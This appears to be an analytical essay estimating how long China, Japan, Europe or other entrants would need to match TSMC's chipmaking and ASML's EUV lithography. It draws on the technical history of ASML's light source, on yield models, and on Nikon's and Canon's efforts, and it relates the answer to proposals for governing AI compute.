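# How long new entrants would need to match leading-edge chip fabrication and EUV lithography

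## What has to be copied, and how to count the time

TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that manufactures chips designed by others), makes most of the world's most advanced computer chips. Only Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States are near its level. All three print their finest patterns with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells these machines, which use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm). China cannot buy them and is trying to build its own. Japan and Europe can buy them, but their own companies do not yet make leading-edge chips in volume. How many years would any of these entrants need to match TSMC and ASML?

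Several proposals for governing AI depend on how long new entrants would need to catch up. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, describes a regime in which governments cap the size of AI training runs and track new AI chips so that only monitored data centres receive them. He thinks tracking is feasible because so few fabs (chip factories) and suppliers take part in production. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) adds that governments could, in the worst case, halt production, and that no covert fab could make frontier AI chips today. The draft treaty notes in If Anyone Builds It's *AI Chip Production Monitoring* also describe the supply chain as "hard to clandestinely replicate". These plans would work only as long as production stays this concentrated. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this period a window of opportunity, but the estimate it quotes for Chinese self-sufficiency,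 "years if not decades away", gives little idea of how long the window will last.

### How a chip is made

A chip starts as part of a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 mm across. The fab builds circuits on it layer by layer, and most layers go through roughly the same cycle, which *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023) explains for lay readers. A deposition tool lays a thin film of conducting or insulating material on the wafer. Another tool coats the film with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light strikes it. The lithography machine, or scanner, projects a reduced image of a mask's pattern onto the resist. With the more common type of resist, a developing bath washes away the exposed areas and leaves a stencil. An etching tool then cuts through the gaps in the stencil into the material below. For some layers the fab also fires ions into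 the silicon to change how it conducts. Then it strips the remaining resist, inspects the wafer and starts on the next layer.

Modern chips have up to 100 layers, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*, and each has to be aligned with the one below with nanometre precision. Engineers call this alignment overlay. The number of steps depends on what one counts as a step. ASML gives hundreds, Li gives thousands, and the OECD, as cited in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), gives more than one thousand, with as many as 500 specialised chemicals for some chips. If there were a thousand steps and each spoiled one chip in a thousand, only 37% of the chips would survive. For 90% to survive, each step could spoil only about one in ten thousand.

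Mistakes also take a long time to show up. Li puts the time from design to production at more than three months, so an engineer who changes an early step may wait weeks to see the effect in finished chips. Fabs can shorten the wait by inspecting wafers along the way and running many batches at once, but they cannot eliminate it.

Different companies do different parts of this work. Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm design chips but own no fabs. Foundries such as TSMC manufacture for them, while Intel and Samsung both design and manufacture. Toolmakers supply the machines, including scanners from ASML and etching systems from Lam Research in the United States. Materials companies such as JSR and Fujifilm supply the resist. An AI chip also needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce. A packaging step then joins the memory to the processor, and *How to Catch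 a GPU* finds no alternative to TSMC for this step at comparable scale or yield. A country that copied the scanner perfectly would still be unable to make leading-edge chips if it lacked another essential type of machine.

### What the wavelength decides

Lithography gets most of the attention because it sets how small the features on a chip can be. ASML gives the governing rule, the Rayleigh criterion. Applied to a dense row of lines it reads:

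half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The pitch is the distance from the centre of one line to the centre of the next, and the half-pitch is half of that. The numerical aperture (NA) measures how much light the optics can collect. The factor k1 covers everything else in the process, such as the mask, the resist and the angle of illumination. Engineers can lower k1, but its physical limit is 0.25.

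The generation before EUV, immersion DUV, uses deep-ultraviolet light at 193 nm with water between the lens and the wafer. The NA is 1.35 in ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2000i* and every other top immersion scanner. At the physical limit the formula gives 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nm, which is a pitch of about 72 nm. Real machines fall slightly short. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi* has a stated resolution of 38 nm, which means a pitch of 76 nm and a k1 of about 0.27. The chip industry's roadmap, ITRS's *Lithography* (2011), put the limit of a single optical exposure at a half-pitch of 40 nm, or a pitch of 80 nm. The formula leaves little room for improvement because the light source fixes the wavelength, the NA is already the industry's highest, and k1 is nearly at its floor. To print finer lines, a chipmaker must either build up one layer in several steps (multi-patterning) or switch to light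 with a shorter wavelength.

EUV scanners use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm and have an NA of 0.33, so the formula gives a physical limit of 0.25 × 13.5 / 0.33, or about 10 nm. Semiconductor Engineering's *Manufacturing Bits* puts their resolution in practice at 13 nm, which is a pitch of 26 nm. Printed Electronics Now (2021) reported that ASML and the Belgian research institute imec had reached a pitch of 24 nm in an experiment at the edge of what the machine can do. The wavelength is fourteen times shorter than in immersion DUV, but the optics collect light over a much narrower range of angles, so resolution improves only about threefold.

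That gain reorganised the industry. By the time of IRDS's *Lithography & Patterning* (2023), the successor to the earlier roadmap, advanced processors depended on EUV, although chipmakers still used multi-patterning alongside it.

The formula leaves out some of what a copied scanner would need, including speed and accurate alignment. The NXT:1980Fi exposes 330 wafers an hour and aligns layers printed on different machines to within 2.5 nm. A rival with the same 38 nm resolution that aligned layers only to within 5 nm would print good lines but could put them out of line with the layer below.

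### Yield and the size of the chip

Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. The simplest model, set out in IEEE's *Integrated circuit yield*, needs only the area of the chip, A, and the average number of defects per square centimetre, D:

Y = exp(−A × D)

A large AI processor could plausibly have an area of 6 cm². The largest area an EUV scanner such as ASML's NXE:3600D can expose at once is 26 by 33 mm, or 8.6 cm². At 0.1 defects per cm², the yield for a 6 cm² chip is exp(−0.6), or about 55%. At 0.5 defects per cm², it is exp(−3), or about 5%. For a 1 cm² phone chip, the yields at these two defect densities are 90% and 61%.

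Cutress (2020), in *'Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm'*, calls a density below 0.5 defects per square centimetre usually good. That is true for phone chips, but a fab at 0.5 would have to throw away nineteen of every twenty large AI chips. According to Cutress's figures, TSMC had reached 0.09 on its 7 nm process three quarters of a year into volume production, and an entrant would have to match that to make large chips economically.

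The model assumes that defects fall evenly across the wafer. Real defects cluster, so several often land on the same chip, and the true yield is higher than the model predicts. The difference is small for small chips and can be large for big ones. Manufacturers can also save some flawed processors by switching off the damaged part. So 5% is pessimistic, but it still illustrates how quickly yield falls with area.

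When a new entrant announces a yield, the figure means little without the size of the chip. AnandTech's *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020* reports an 80% yield for a small test chip, made while TSMC was still in trial production. For the same process at that stage, with about 1.27 defects per cm², AnandTech calculated a yield of 32% for a chip of 1 cm², and the simple formula gives well under 1% for a chip of 6 cm².

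### Five finishing lines

Announcements about new entrants tend to run together several quite different achievements:

1. A machine emits light of the right wavelength.
2. The machine exposes its first wafer.
3. A fab uses it to make some chips that work.
4. A fab runs it in volume production, for sale and month after month, at a fixed node.
5. The entrant matches whatever the leader is making at the time.

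A node is a generation of manufacturing process. Companies name nodes "7 nm", "5 nm" and so on, but the number no longer measures any feature on the chip.

ASML's history shows how far apart these milestones can be. It shipped its first sample EUV machines in 2006, and TSMC and Samsung were making advanced chips with EUV by 2019, according to Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?*. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* points out that "pre-commercial" would have described ASML's machines for all thirteen of those years, so a forecast that China will have a "pre-commercial" EUV tool by some date is very imprecise. The same group criticises a public forecasting question about a "fully functional" EUV machine because a single prototype might satisfy it. The end of ASML's thirteen years also depends on the definition used, since Semiconductor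 Engineering dates the insertion of EUV scanners at Samsung and TSMC to 2018.

During that wait, throughput had replaced the printing of fine lines as the main obstacle. Martin van den Brink, then ASML's technology chief, reported in SPIE's *Lithography continues to drive Moore's law* that its EUV scanners were already producing 16 nm lines to specification. But at customers' sites they had processed at most a little over 600 wafers in 24 hours, while an immersion scanner had processed more than 5,250 in a day. His schedule called for about 1,500 a day in 2016. Although he knew the machine about as well as anyone, volume production came some three years later than that.

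Delivery to a customer doesn't prove that a machine is in use, either. An executive at a Chinese equipment maker told Nikkei Asia about visiting a chipmaker where a scanner from SMEE, China's oldest lithography company, still did not work properly after a year on site. This is one anecdote from someone in a neighbouring business, but the machine was far simpler than an EUV scanner.

AI Futures Project argues that the fourth line, large-scale commercial production, is the one that matters. But a government might not care whether production is profitable. Nikkei Asia reports that SMIC, China's leading foundry, and the memory maker CXMT kept testing domestic equipment despite significant yield losses. As a rough estimate from the yield formula, a fab with a 5% yield needs about eleven times as many wafers per good chip as one with a 55% yield. A state can pay for the silicon, but those wafers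 also take eleven times as many scanner hours, and a cut-off entrant is short of scanners. Subsidies can therefore bring the fourth line closer, but mainly for an entrant that already has scanners to spare.

The fifth line is a moving target because the leading edge keeps advancing. TSMC began 7 nm production in 2018, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips* puts the start of 2 nm in the last quarter of 2025. That is three steps (5, 3 and 2 nm) in about seven and a half years, or one every two and a half years. If an entrant eight years behind took only a year and a half over each step, it would gain one year per step. It would need to keep up that pace for eight steps, or twelve years, to catch up. ASML is also improving its tools, and its *TWINSCAN EXE* line, with an NA of 0.55, brings the resolution down to 8 nm.

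The relevant line depends on the purpose of the estimate. For a company that wants to win TSMC's customers, it is the fifth. For the governance proposals, the fourth is enough, because most AI chips are made on versions of TSMC's 5 nm process, which dates from 2020, according to the notes from If Anyone Builds It. A country that could make such chips in quantity without any monitoring would undermine chip tracking even if TSMC were several nodes ahead by then.

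### The machine and the factory

Copying ASML and copying TSMC are separate jobs. The first means building a product with more than 100,000 components from a network of 5,100 suppliers, according to AI Futures Project. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told Nikkei Asia that the people who work on the light source mostly do not know how the optics work, and that anyone would find it "extremely difficult" to reproduce an EUV machine in a few years. Fouquet has an obvious interest in that being true, but Chiang Shang-yi, a former head of research at TSMC who has less of an interest, considers ASML's position in EUV more exclusive than TSMC's in chipmaking.

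Spending more money does little to shorten the time it takes to bring a chip factory to full production. McKinsey's *Semiconductor design and manufacturing* estimates that building a fab and installing the tools takes 12 to 24 months, and reaching full capacity takes another 12 to 18. A company that can buy every machine would therefore need two to three and a half years, and a new entrant must add the time it takes to develop or license a process. Even with EUV machines, an entrant could still trail the leader. Samsung and Intel buy them from ASML just as TSMC does, yet TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips used for AI.

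Part of the reason is experience that carries over from one node to the next. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*, TSMC's 2 nm process in April 2025 had fewer defects than its 3, 5 and 7 nm processes had at the same stage, even though it was the company's first to use a new type of transistor. Much of that experience is tacit, meaning that engineers know it but nobody has fully written it down.

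Japan and Europe need to match only the factory, but China has to match both the factory and the EUV scanner, and the two problems are linked. A toolmaker finds the faults in its scanner by watching it run real wafers in a good fab; the manager in charge of EUV at TSMC described his company and ASML as "one team". AI Futures Project notes that a fab still struggling with its own process makes a poorer partner, because its engineers may be unable to tell whether the scanner or some other step caused a bad wafer.

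## How ASML built the EUV machine, and how long each part took

ASML began its EUV programme in 1997. Jos Benschop, the engineer who led it, expected volume production in 2006, but it didn't start until 2019. That year Benschop held up a Samsung phone at a workshop and admitted that he was thirteen years late, according to *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), a history that ASML published.

This delay came mainly from the light source, with little of it due to the optics. Van den Brink's figures showed that ASML's scanners could print fine lines years before they could expose enough wafers. *EUV lithography* (Banine, 2013) reported that the source gave a steady 50 W in November 2013. Chipmakers wanted 250 W, and ASML needed four more years to ship a source that strong.

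### From a tin droplet to the wafer

ASML makes 13.5 nm light from plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost some of their electrons. *Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography* (Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues, 2017) describes the source, which they developed at Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML now owns. A generator melts tin and pushes it through a nozzle to form 50,000 droplets a second, each about 30 micrometres across. Each droplet has to arrive within about two micrometres of its target, where a carbon-dioxide laser hits it twice. A weak pre-pulse spreads the droplet into a wider, thinner cloud that fills the beam of the main pulse. The main pulse then heats the cloud into a plasma that emits EUV light. A bowl-shaped mirror, the collector, focuses the light on a small opening into the scanner. Source power is the EUV light, in watts, that passes through this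 opening.

Very little of the laser's energy gets that far. *EUV Source for Lithography* (Fomenkov, 2018) gives operating figures for a 250 W source. The main pulses deliver 21.5 kW to the droplets, and the tin converts 6% of that into light of the right wavelength, or about 1,290 W. The collector reflects 41% of the light, which leaves about 530 W. The source keeps another 10% in reserve to correct for weak pulses. Some light also misses the collector, and gas in the chamber absorbs some more.

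Low-pressure hydrogen protects the collector mirror from tin. Each burst of plasma throws tin towards the mirror, where even a thin film would absorb the light. The hydrogen slows the tin ions before they hit. Some of it also splits into single atoms, which react with tin on the mirror to form stannane, a gas that the vacuum pumps remove. Stannane can break down again and put the tin back, so fresh hydrogen has to keep flowing. *Advances in EUV light sources* (Farrar, La Fontaine and colleagues, 2012) reports that a collector in 2011 lost 10% of its reflectivity after 2 billion pulses, or eleven hours of firing. By 2018 collectors in customers' fabs lasted about 150 billion pulses, or five weeks of continuous firing. Chipmakers therefore went into volume production with collectors that they had to keep replacing, although the industry's early target for such parts had been 30,000 hours, more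 than three years.

Inside the scanner the light meets more mirrors, because glass lenses would absorb it. Carl Zeiss, a German optics company, makes them. Each mirror carries many alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, and the weak reflections from all these layers add up at 13.5 nm. The surface has to be extraordinarily smooth: if a mirror were the size of Germany, its flaws would measure only millimetres, by the comparison in Works in Progress' *The world’s most complex machine* (2026). Even so, each mirror reflects less than 70% of the light. Fomenkov and colleagues count ten reflections between the opening and the wafer, at 67% each:

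0.67^10 ≈ 0.018

So less than 2% of the light gets through. (Eleven reflections at 70% give almost the same result.) Because the losses compound from mirror to mirror, a rival whose mirrors reflected 60% would get only 0.6% of the light through, and would need a source three times as powerful to expose wafers at the same speed.

One of those ten reflections is at the mask. An ordinary mask is a glass plate that light shines through, but an EUV mask has to be a mirror. Benschop (2010), in *EUV*, lists its parts: a 6 mm plate of glass that hardly expands when heated, about 200 nm of mirror layers, and a patterned absorber 50 to 70 nm thick on top. A flaw in the mirror layers, or a speck of dust on the mask, can print on every chip. Chipmakers usually protect a mask with a pellicle, a thin film that holds dust away from the surface. In 2018 the best EUV pellicle let through 83% of the light,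 and the light has to cross it twice, so nearly a third was lost. With the pellicle on, throughput fell from 140 wafers an hour to 116.

Air also absorbs EUV, so the whole light path is in a vacuum. ASML already had a successful platform, Twinscan, in which one stage measures a wafer while another holds a second wafer under the light. But the company had to design an entirely new platform for EUV, Semiconductor Digest reports. Many ordinary materials give off gas in a vacuum, and Benschop told Hofman that the engineers had to rethink which ones they could use and how to clean them. The stage positions the wafer to within less than a nanometre and corrects its position 20,000 times a second, according to Nikkei Asia. In ASML's 2010 tests, the two stages swapped places about 185 times between interruptions, which is about three hours of work at the planned 60 wafers an hour.

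The resist determines the dose, which is the amount of light each wafer needs, measured in millijoules per square centimetre (mJ/cm²). An EUV photon carries fourteen times as much energy as a photon at 193 nm, so the same dose contains a fourteenth as many photons. At 20 mJ/cm², about 1,400 photons land on a square 10 nm wide. By chance alone, the number varies by nearly 3% between such squares, and because the resist absorbs only some of the photons, the real variation is larger. Fomenkov and colleagues put the tolerance for critical features at a few percent. A higher dose reduces the variation but takes longer to deliver. ASML's planning figure rose from 5 mJ/cm² for its first demonstration tools to 20 for its production machines, so the source needed four times the power to keep the exposure time the same.

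All of this bears on throughput. The time per wafer is roughly:

seconds per wafer = E / source power + overhead

The time per wafer is the exposure time, which depends on the source power, the dose and the optics, plus an overhead for moving and measuring. Fomenkov's slides give 125 wafers an hour at about 200 W and 140 at 246 W, or 28.8 and 25.7 seconds per wafer. A rough fit to those two points gives about 16 seconds of exposure at 200 W and 12 seconds of overhead. With a 10 W source, the exposure would take more than five minutes, and the same scanner would process about ten wafers an hour.

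The stages matter more at high power. heise online's *EUV Lithography* reports that ASML expects 330 wafers an hour by 2030, or one every 11 seconds. The 2018 machine spent about that long per wafer on overhead alone.

### Laboratory work and demonstration tools, 1985 to 2006

Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese telephone company NTT, projected the first EUV images in the mid-1980s. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) recounts that when he presented them in 1986, his audience seemed unwilling to believe he had made an image by bending X-rays. Bell Laboratories took a similar idea to the US government that year, and a reviewer replied that silicon chips would never need features as small as 100 nm. By the early 1990s, Bell and the US government's Sandia National Laboratories had demonstrated a system that used light from a laser plasma. In 1992,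 Intel's chief executive approved $200 million for EUV research.

The US Department of Energy then cut its funding, and in 1997 Intel led a group of chipmakers in founding EUV LLC, a consortium that paid the national laboratories to continue their work. VerWey puts the commitment at $250 million, and Works in Progress gives a total of more than $270 million over six years. The consortium wanted a production-ready machine in a fab by 2004 but delivered only a prototype.

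ASML joined the consortium in 1999. In return it promised to build a factory in the United States and buy 55% of the components from American suppliers, a commitment that nobody enforced, according to Works in Progress. The US government kept out ASML's Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon. In 2001 ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, the American lithography company in the consortium, and became the only scanner maker with full access to the consortium's results.

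In the same year ASML assigned what Hofman calls a small group with modest resources to build a prototype. The group finished in 2006, when ASML shipped one demonstration tool to imec in Belgium and another to a research college in Albany, New York. These tools had a light source of about 8 W and exposed about four wafers an hour. By early 2010 the tools had exposed a little over 3,000 research wafers, fewer than a good immersion scanner processes in a day.

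Progress was slow in some of those years because chipmakers did not urgently need EUV. VerWey explains that immersion DUV and multi-patterning kept chips shrinking for much longer than the industry had expected. Many also doubted that EUV would ever be profitable. In 2005 a keynote speaker predicted, "No one will ever print a wafer for profit with EUV." Benschop reported that by 2010 about 1,000 people were working on the next machine, far more than the small group of 2001.

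### Source power against the schedule

That next machine was the NXE:3100, a pre-production scanner that ASML first shipped in 2010, to a Samsung research site. Earlier that year Benschop had presented a schedule for the source's power: more than 100 W in 2010, more than 250 W in 2012 and more than 350 W in 2013. The table lists these targets beside the power ASML and Cymer achieved.

| Year | Benschop's schedule | In customers' fabs | On development machines |
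|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | over 100 W | | |
| 2011 | | 10 W | |
| 2012 | over 250 W | 20 W | 50 W, without dose control |
| 2013 | over 350 W | | 50 W, with dose control |
| 2014 | | 40 W by mid-year, later 80 W and 100 W | |
| 2015–16 | | | 210 W for one hour |
| 2017 | | 250 W, shipping from the end of the year | |
| 2021 | | 250 W | |
| 2026 | | 600 W | 1,000 W |

The light source reached 100 W at least four years late and 250 W five years late. The 350 W target slipped by eight years or more. *Performance and availability of EUV Sources in high volume manufacturing* (Brandt, Graham and Fomenkov, 2021) still gave 250 W for the latest sources in the field. By February 2026 the strongest industrial source produced 600 W, according to *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (van Gerven, 2026). ASML had also just demonstrated 1,000 W. TechSpot reports that it did this by doubling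 the number of droplets per second and adding another laser pulse to shape them.

During the worst of the delay, ASML and Cymer kept announcing good results. In September 2008 ASML said a prototype had reached 100 W "on schedule" (ASML, 2008). Cymer shipped its first source about a year before the first scanners were due. It announced 75 W at the time and expected 100 W within the same quarter, according to Silicon Semiconductor. Yet in 2011 the sources in customers' fabs delivered 10 W.

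The difference comes mostly from how power is measured. ASML's 100 W was burst power, which a source can produce only for a moment before heat, debris and drifting droplets spoil its aim. A scanner needs steady power for hours, with every exposure within about half a percent of the intended dose. Farrar and colleagues, who worked at Cymer, gave four figures in a 2012 paper. An experimental source reached 158 W while firing about 3% of the time. Another reached 90 W while firing 20% of the time, which averages 18 W. A third averaged 50 W with no active control of the dose. Only the fourth figure, 20 W, came from sources that chipmakers were using to expose wafers in fabs. The power reported for a new Chinese light source is hard to interpret without knowing which of these four it resembles.

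The specialists also misjudged how far they had to go. Benschop's slides show that specialists ranked the source as their most serious problem from 2006 to 2008, but ranked the mask first in 2009. In his talk, he estimated that source power was still short by about a factor of two. The next year, sources in the field were 25 times weaker than the 250 W that production would need. Benschop did warn in the same talk, though, that collectors still had to show a lifetime a thousand times longer.

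Van Gerven (2025), in *ASML’s road to 1000-watt EUV source power*, considers the light source by far the main reason why EUV missed its planned introduction around 2010. The problem was clear by 2011, and van Gerven quotes Van den Brink as conceding that the source was "obviously not a great story".

### How ASML and its partners fixed the source

The first big decision was what to turn into plasma. ASML had pursued xenon, according to AI Futures Project, and Cymer had at one stage backed lithium. Laser Focus World's *EUV-source power rises* reported an efficiency of 3% for lithium. Xenon is a gas, so it leaves no film on the mirrors. But in tests described by Farrar and colleagues, a carbon-dioxide laser converted only 0.5 to 1% of its energy into useful light with xenon, compared with 4 to 5% with tin. A 250 W xenon source at 1% would have needed a laser about six times as powerful as the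 one ASML uses. The developers chose tin and the carbon-dioxide laser in 2006, which meant they had to keep tin off the collector.

The laboratory tests used flat, solid tin targets, and droplets were much harder to hit well. In the first sources that ASML shipped, each droplet acted as a mirror that completed the laser, which fired as the droplet crossed the beam. This needed no separate timing, but Cymer could not control the shape of the pulse, and only 0.8% of the energy became useful light. Cymer then changed to a small seed laser that fires when a droplet arrives, followed by a chain of amplifiers. This change alone raised the efficiency only to about 1%. Adding the pre-pulse raised it to 2.5% by 2013, and better control of the tin cloud took it above 5% in 2015, which matched the laboratory result with flat tin.

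Between 2011 and 2018, the laser power reaching the tin droplets rose from 8 to 21.5 kW, a factor of 2.7, while the conversion efficiency rose by a factor of 7.5. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning how to prepare and hit the droplets.

Trumpf, a German company, builds the laser. In 2015 it announced an $80 million factory for EUV lasers, which Laser Focus World's *The secret of EUV generation* (2017) treats as a sign of growing confidence in the technology. One of the last obstacles to a steady 250 W was interference between the seed laser and its amplifiers. Trumpf and ASML built a module to isolate the two and took it from prototype to industrial product in nine months, according to Trumpf. ASML first showed 250 W with a prototype in May 2017 and with the industrial version that December.

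ASML was short of money by 2012. That year it sold 23% of its shares to its three biggest customers, who also agreed to pay for EUV research over five years. VerWey puts Intel's commitment at $4 billion and Samsung's and TSMC's at $1 billion each. ASML also agreed to buy Cymer for $2.5 billion and completed the purchase in 2013.

Farrar and colleagues were already publishing results with a pre-pulse from December 2011 and February 2012, months before ASML offered to buy Cymer. This doesn't fit Works in Progress's claim that the purchase led to the move from one laser pulse to two. The purchase did bring money and direct control when Cymer had to turn a promising experiment into a product. The investment also gave the customers a stake in the outcome. TSMC's engineers worked with ASML's until the machine could expose 500 wafers a day for a month. During this period the joint team redesigned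 the droplet generator to make droplets about half as large, which gave the same light with much less debris.

After the light source reached 250 W, ASML still had to make the machines available for more of the time. It began shipping the NXE:3400B, its first scanner for volume production, in 2017. At the end of March 2018 these machines were available for work only 40% of the time, and by November 70 to 80%. Fomenkov reports that machines at one customer's site averaged more than 1,000 wafers a day over six weeks. A scanner running at 125 wafers an hour around the clock would expose 3,000 a day. Samsung's first phones with EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019, and TSMC started 5 nm production in 2020. In 2021 Brandt, Graham and Fomenkov reported 92% availability for the latest sources.

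### Cost, suppliers and output

The early work cost far less than what followed. De Ingenieur, a Dutch engineering magazine, put the cost of ASML's programme at €250–300 million when the company was aiming at 32 nm features. ASML paid most of it, and the Dutch state contributed €43 million between 2001 and 2005. By 2015 ASML was spending more than $1 billion a year on all its research and development. Works in Progress cites estimates that the whole industry had put more than $20 billion into EUV by 2014. That figure probably includes work on masks, resists and rival light sources that a single company's accounts would leave out, but a new entrant would have to pay for much of the same work.

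The price of a machine also rose. According to VerWey, toolmakers quoted $15–20 million in 2001, and ASML's first pre-production system cost $120 million in 2010. The newest type, with an NA of 0.55, costs $350 million.

VerWey reports that ASML makes only about 15% of an EUV machine. The rest comes from suppliers, most of which are small and a few of which are very hard to replace. Zeiss makes all the projection optics, and in 2016 ASML bought nearly a quarter of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes them. VDL, a Dutch company, makes the vessel in which the tin explodes and the equipment that handles the wafers. ASML tries to account for less than a quarter of each supplier's revenue, so that slumps in the chip industry do not ruin its suppliers.

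ASML also took time to scale up production. Chipmakers were running 34 of its production-type EUV systems in November 2018, and ASML shipped its hundredth EUV system in December 2020. In 2022 it was making about 40 a year and planned to reach about 60. The head of its EUV factory told Hofman that the hardest part was raising the suppliers' capacity. Zeiss, for example, needs a year to build the 65,000-part optical system for one of the newest machines, so to deliver twenty a year it must have about twenty under construction at any time.

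### Which years a follower could skip

A newcomer could skip most of the two decades from 1985 to 2006, which researchers spent finding out whether EUV could print a pattern at all, and then which wavelength, fuel and laser to use. AI Futures Project notes that ASML's route is extensively documented, so a newcomer would know that xenon was a dead end. Cymer's engineers have published the size and speed of the droplets, the effect of the pre-pulse and the chemistry that cleans the collector. A newcomer would also know that the machine works, which even specialists doubted in 2005.

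The mirrors are the main exception. Optics took up so little of ASML's time because Zeiss was already among the world's best optics makers when the programme began, and another company cannot get that experience from published papers. Even Zeiss needed more than eight years for the new projection and illumination optics for an NA of 0.55, Nikkei Asia reports. Zeiss put the work on the whole optical system at more than 10 million hours, or roughly 6,000 person-years. A follower without such a supplier could well need longer for the mirrors than ASML needed for the light source.

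A newcomer could skip less of the work ASML did after 2006. Starting with the seed laser and pre-pulse, instead of the simpler design of 2010, would save perhaps two or three years. But by late 2013 ASML had settled on the seed laser and pre-pulse, and its light source was producing a steady 50 W. It had bought Cymer and secured billions from its customers, Zeiss's optics already worked, and TSMC was ready to test the machine in one of the best fabs in the world. It still took four years from then to ship a 250 W source and about seven to reach 5 nm production at TSMC. A newcomer would struggle to do this part faster without suppliers and a fab at least as good.

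Chipmakers also need time to learn to use the machine after it arrives. Benschop told Hofman that they took one or two nodes to use EUV fully, because masks, resists and design software all had to change along with the scanner. Some of that knowledge is now public, and a new entrant can buy some of the materials as long as its suppliers' governments allow it. Each fab still has to tune the materials to its own process, on its own machines.

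A government that puts supply before profit could accept a less powerful light source. ASML's sources reached 100 W about three years before they reached 250 W. By the rough formula above, a scanner with the 2018 machine's stages and optics would expose about 80 wafers an hour at 100 W. The fab would still have to keep the machine running for most of the day, which ASML had not managed by early 2018, when its sources had already reached 250 W.

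## Other attempts at advanced lithography: Nikon, Canon, Russia and American start-ups

Nikon and Canon, the Japanese companies that led the lithography market before ASML, both built EUV machines that could print fine lines. ASML's demonstration tools had reached about the same stage in 2006. Neither Nikon nor Canon went on to sell an EUV scanner. Russia and two American start-ups, xLight and Substrate, have since announced projects based on other kinds of light, but none has reached volume production.

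### Nikon's scanner and why Nikon stopped

In 2001, the year ASML assigned its small group to build a prototype, Japan set up a research association to develop EUV scanners and light sources. Its nine member companies included Nikon, Canon, the light-source makers Ushio and Gigaphoton, and four chipmakers. Canon built a small-field tool, which exposes only a small patch of the wafer and is useful mainly for testing resists and masks. Nikon built a full-field scanner called EUV1. *Development of EUV lithography tools at Nikon* (Murakami, Oshino and colleagues, 2008) reported that EUV1 had printed 25 nm lines in the centre of its field, which put Nikon about two years behind ASML.

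The mask and the wafer stood still for those exposures. A production scanner moves both during exposure, and any mismatch between the two movements blurs the pattern. Nikon installed the machine at Selete, a research company that Japanese chipmakers ran jointly. *Recent progress in developing an extreme ultraviolet full-field exposure tool at Selete* (2009) reports that it again printed 25 nm lines with the mask and wafer still, but only 45 nm lines across the whole field with them moving. By about 2010 EUV1 was printing 24 nm lines and holding overlay to 10 nm. This was good enough for research, but ASML's current immersion scanners hold overlay to 2.5 nm.

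Nikon still planned to build a production scanner. Nikon Precision's *LithoVision Presentations Highlight EUV HVM Challenges* describes a 2011 company event at which Murakami presented the scanner's optical design. The design had an NA above 0.4, compared with 0.33 in the EUV scanners that ASML later sold for volume production, and Nikon wanted it to print lines of 16 to 11 nm. At the same event, an Intel engineer reported on Intel's tests of EUV1. By then Nikon had spent at least ten years on EUV and had reached the second finishing line, exposing wafers, but it never brought the production scanner to market.

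Few newcomers could start with Nikon's experience, although Nikon lacked the American consortium's results. It delivered the first DUV research tool to chip factories in 1988, three years before ASML shipped its first commercial one, as AI Futures Project notes. It also polished its own EUV mirrors, and it had light-source makers and chipmakers in the same country and research programme.

AI Futures Project attributes the failure to economics, arguing that ASML could afford the long wait for a profitable EUV machine only because its biggest customers invested in it. The timing is consistent with this. Those customers bought their shares in 2012, a year after Murakami's talk, which gave the main buyers of advanced scanners a financial stake in Nikon's rival. Nikon was also losing the older business that might have paid for EUV. According to Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *ArF immersion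 scanner*, Nikon and TSMC were among the early proponents of immersion lithography, but by 2024 Nikon had 1.3% of the immersion market and ASML had the rest.

Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, says in The Star's *China's EUV goals not likely this decade* that Nikon and Canon "never cracked EUV" and that nobody can brute-force the technology. He points to the optics and to decades of practice in controlling particles and hydrogen inside the machine. He may be right about the practice, but Nikon stopped too early to test this, and its optics worked. Ushio's light source, which used an electric discharge instead of a laser, had reached tens of watts by the time the Japanese association closed. Cymer's sources in customers' fabs gave 10 W in 2011, although the two figures may not measure the same thing. ASML also fitted a discharge source to one of its first six pre-production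 scanners. So Nikon was not obviously behind on the light source, which delayed ASML the longest, and the economic explanation seems more likely.

### Canon's turn to nanoimprint

Canon had begun work on a different method, nanoimprint lithography, in 2004. The machine presses a patterned mask like a stamp into liquid resist on the wafer, hardens the resist with ultraviolet light and lifts the mask off. It has no projection lens, so the Rayleigh formula does not limit the line width, and it needs no EUV source or vacuum. Canon (2024) gives a minimum line width of 14 nm and equates this with the 5 nm node.

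A nanoimprint stamp is much harder to make than a scanner's mask because it has to carry every feature at its final size, whereas a scanner shrinks the image of its mask. The stamp also touches the wafer, so a particle caught between the two can damage the stamp, which then prints the same flaw repeatedly. The research firm SemiAnalysis concludes that nanoimprint could in theory match or beat EUV, but that in practice it has serious problems with no clear way forward.

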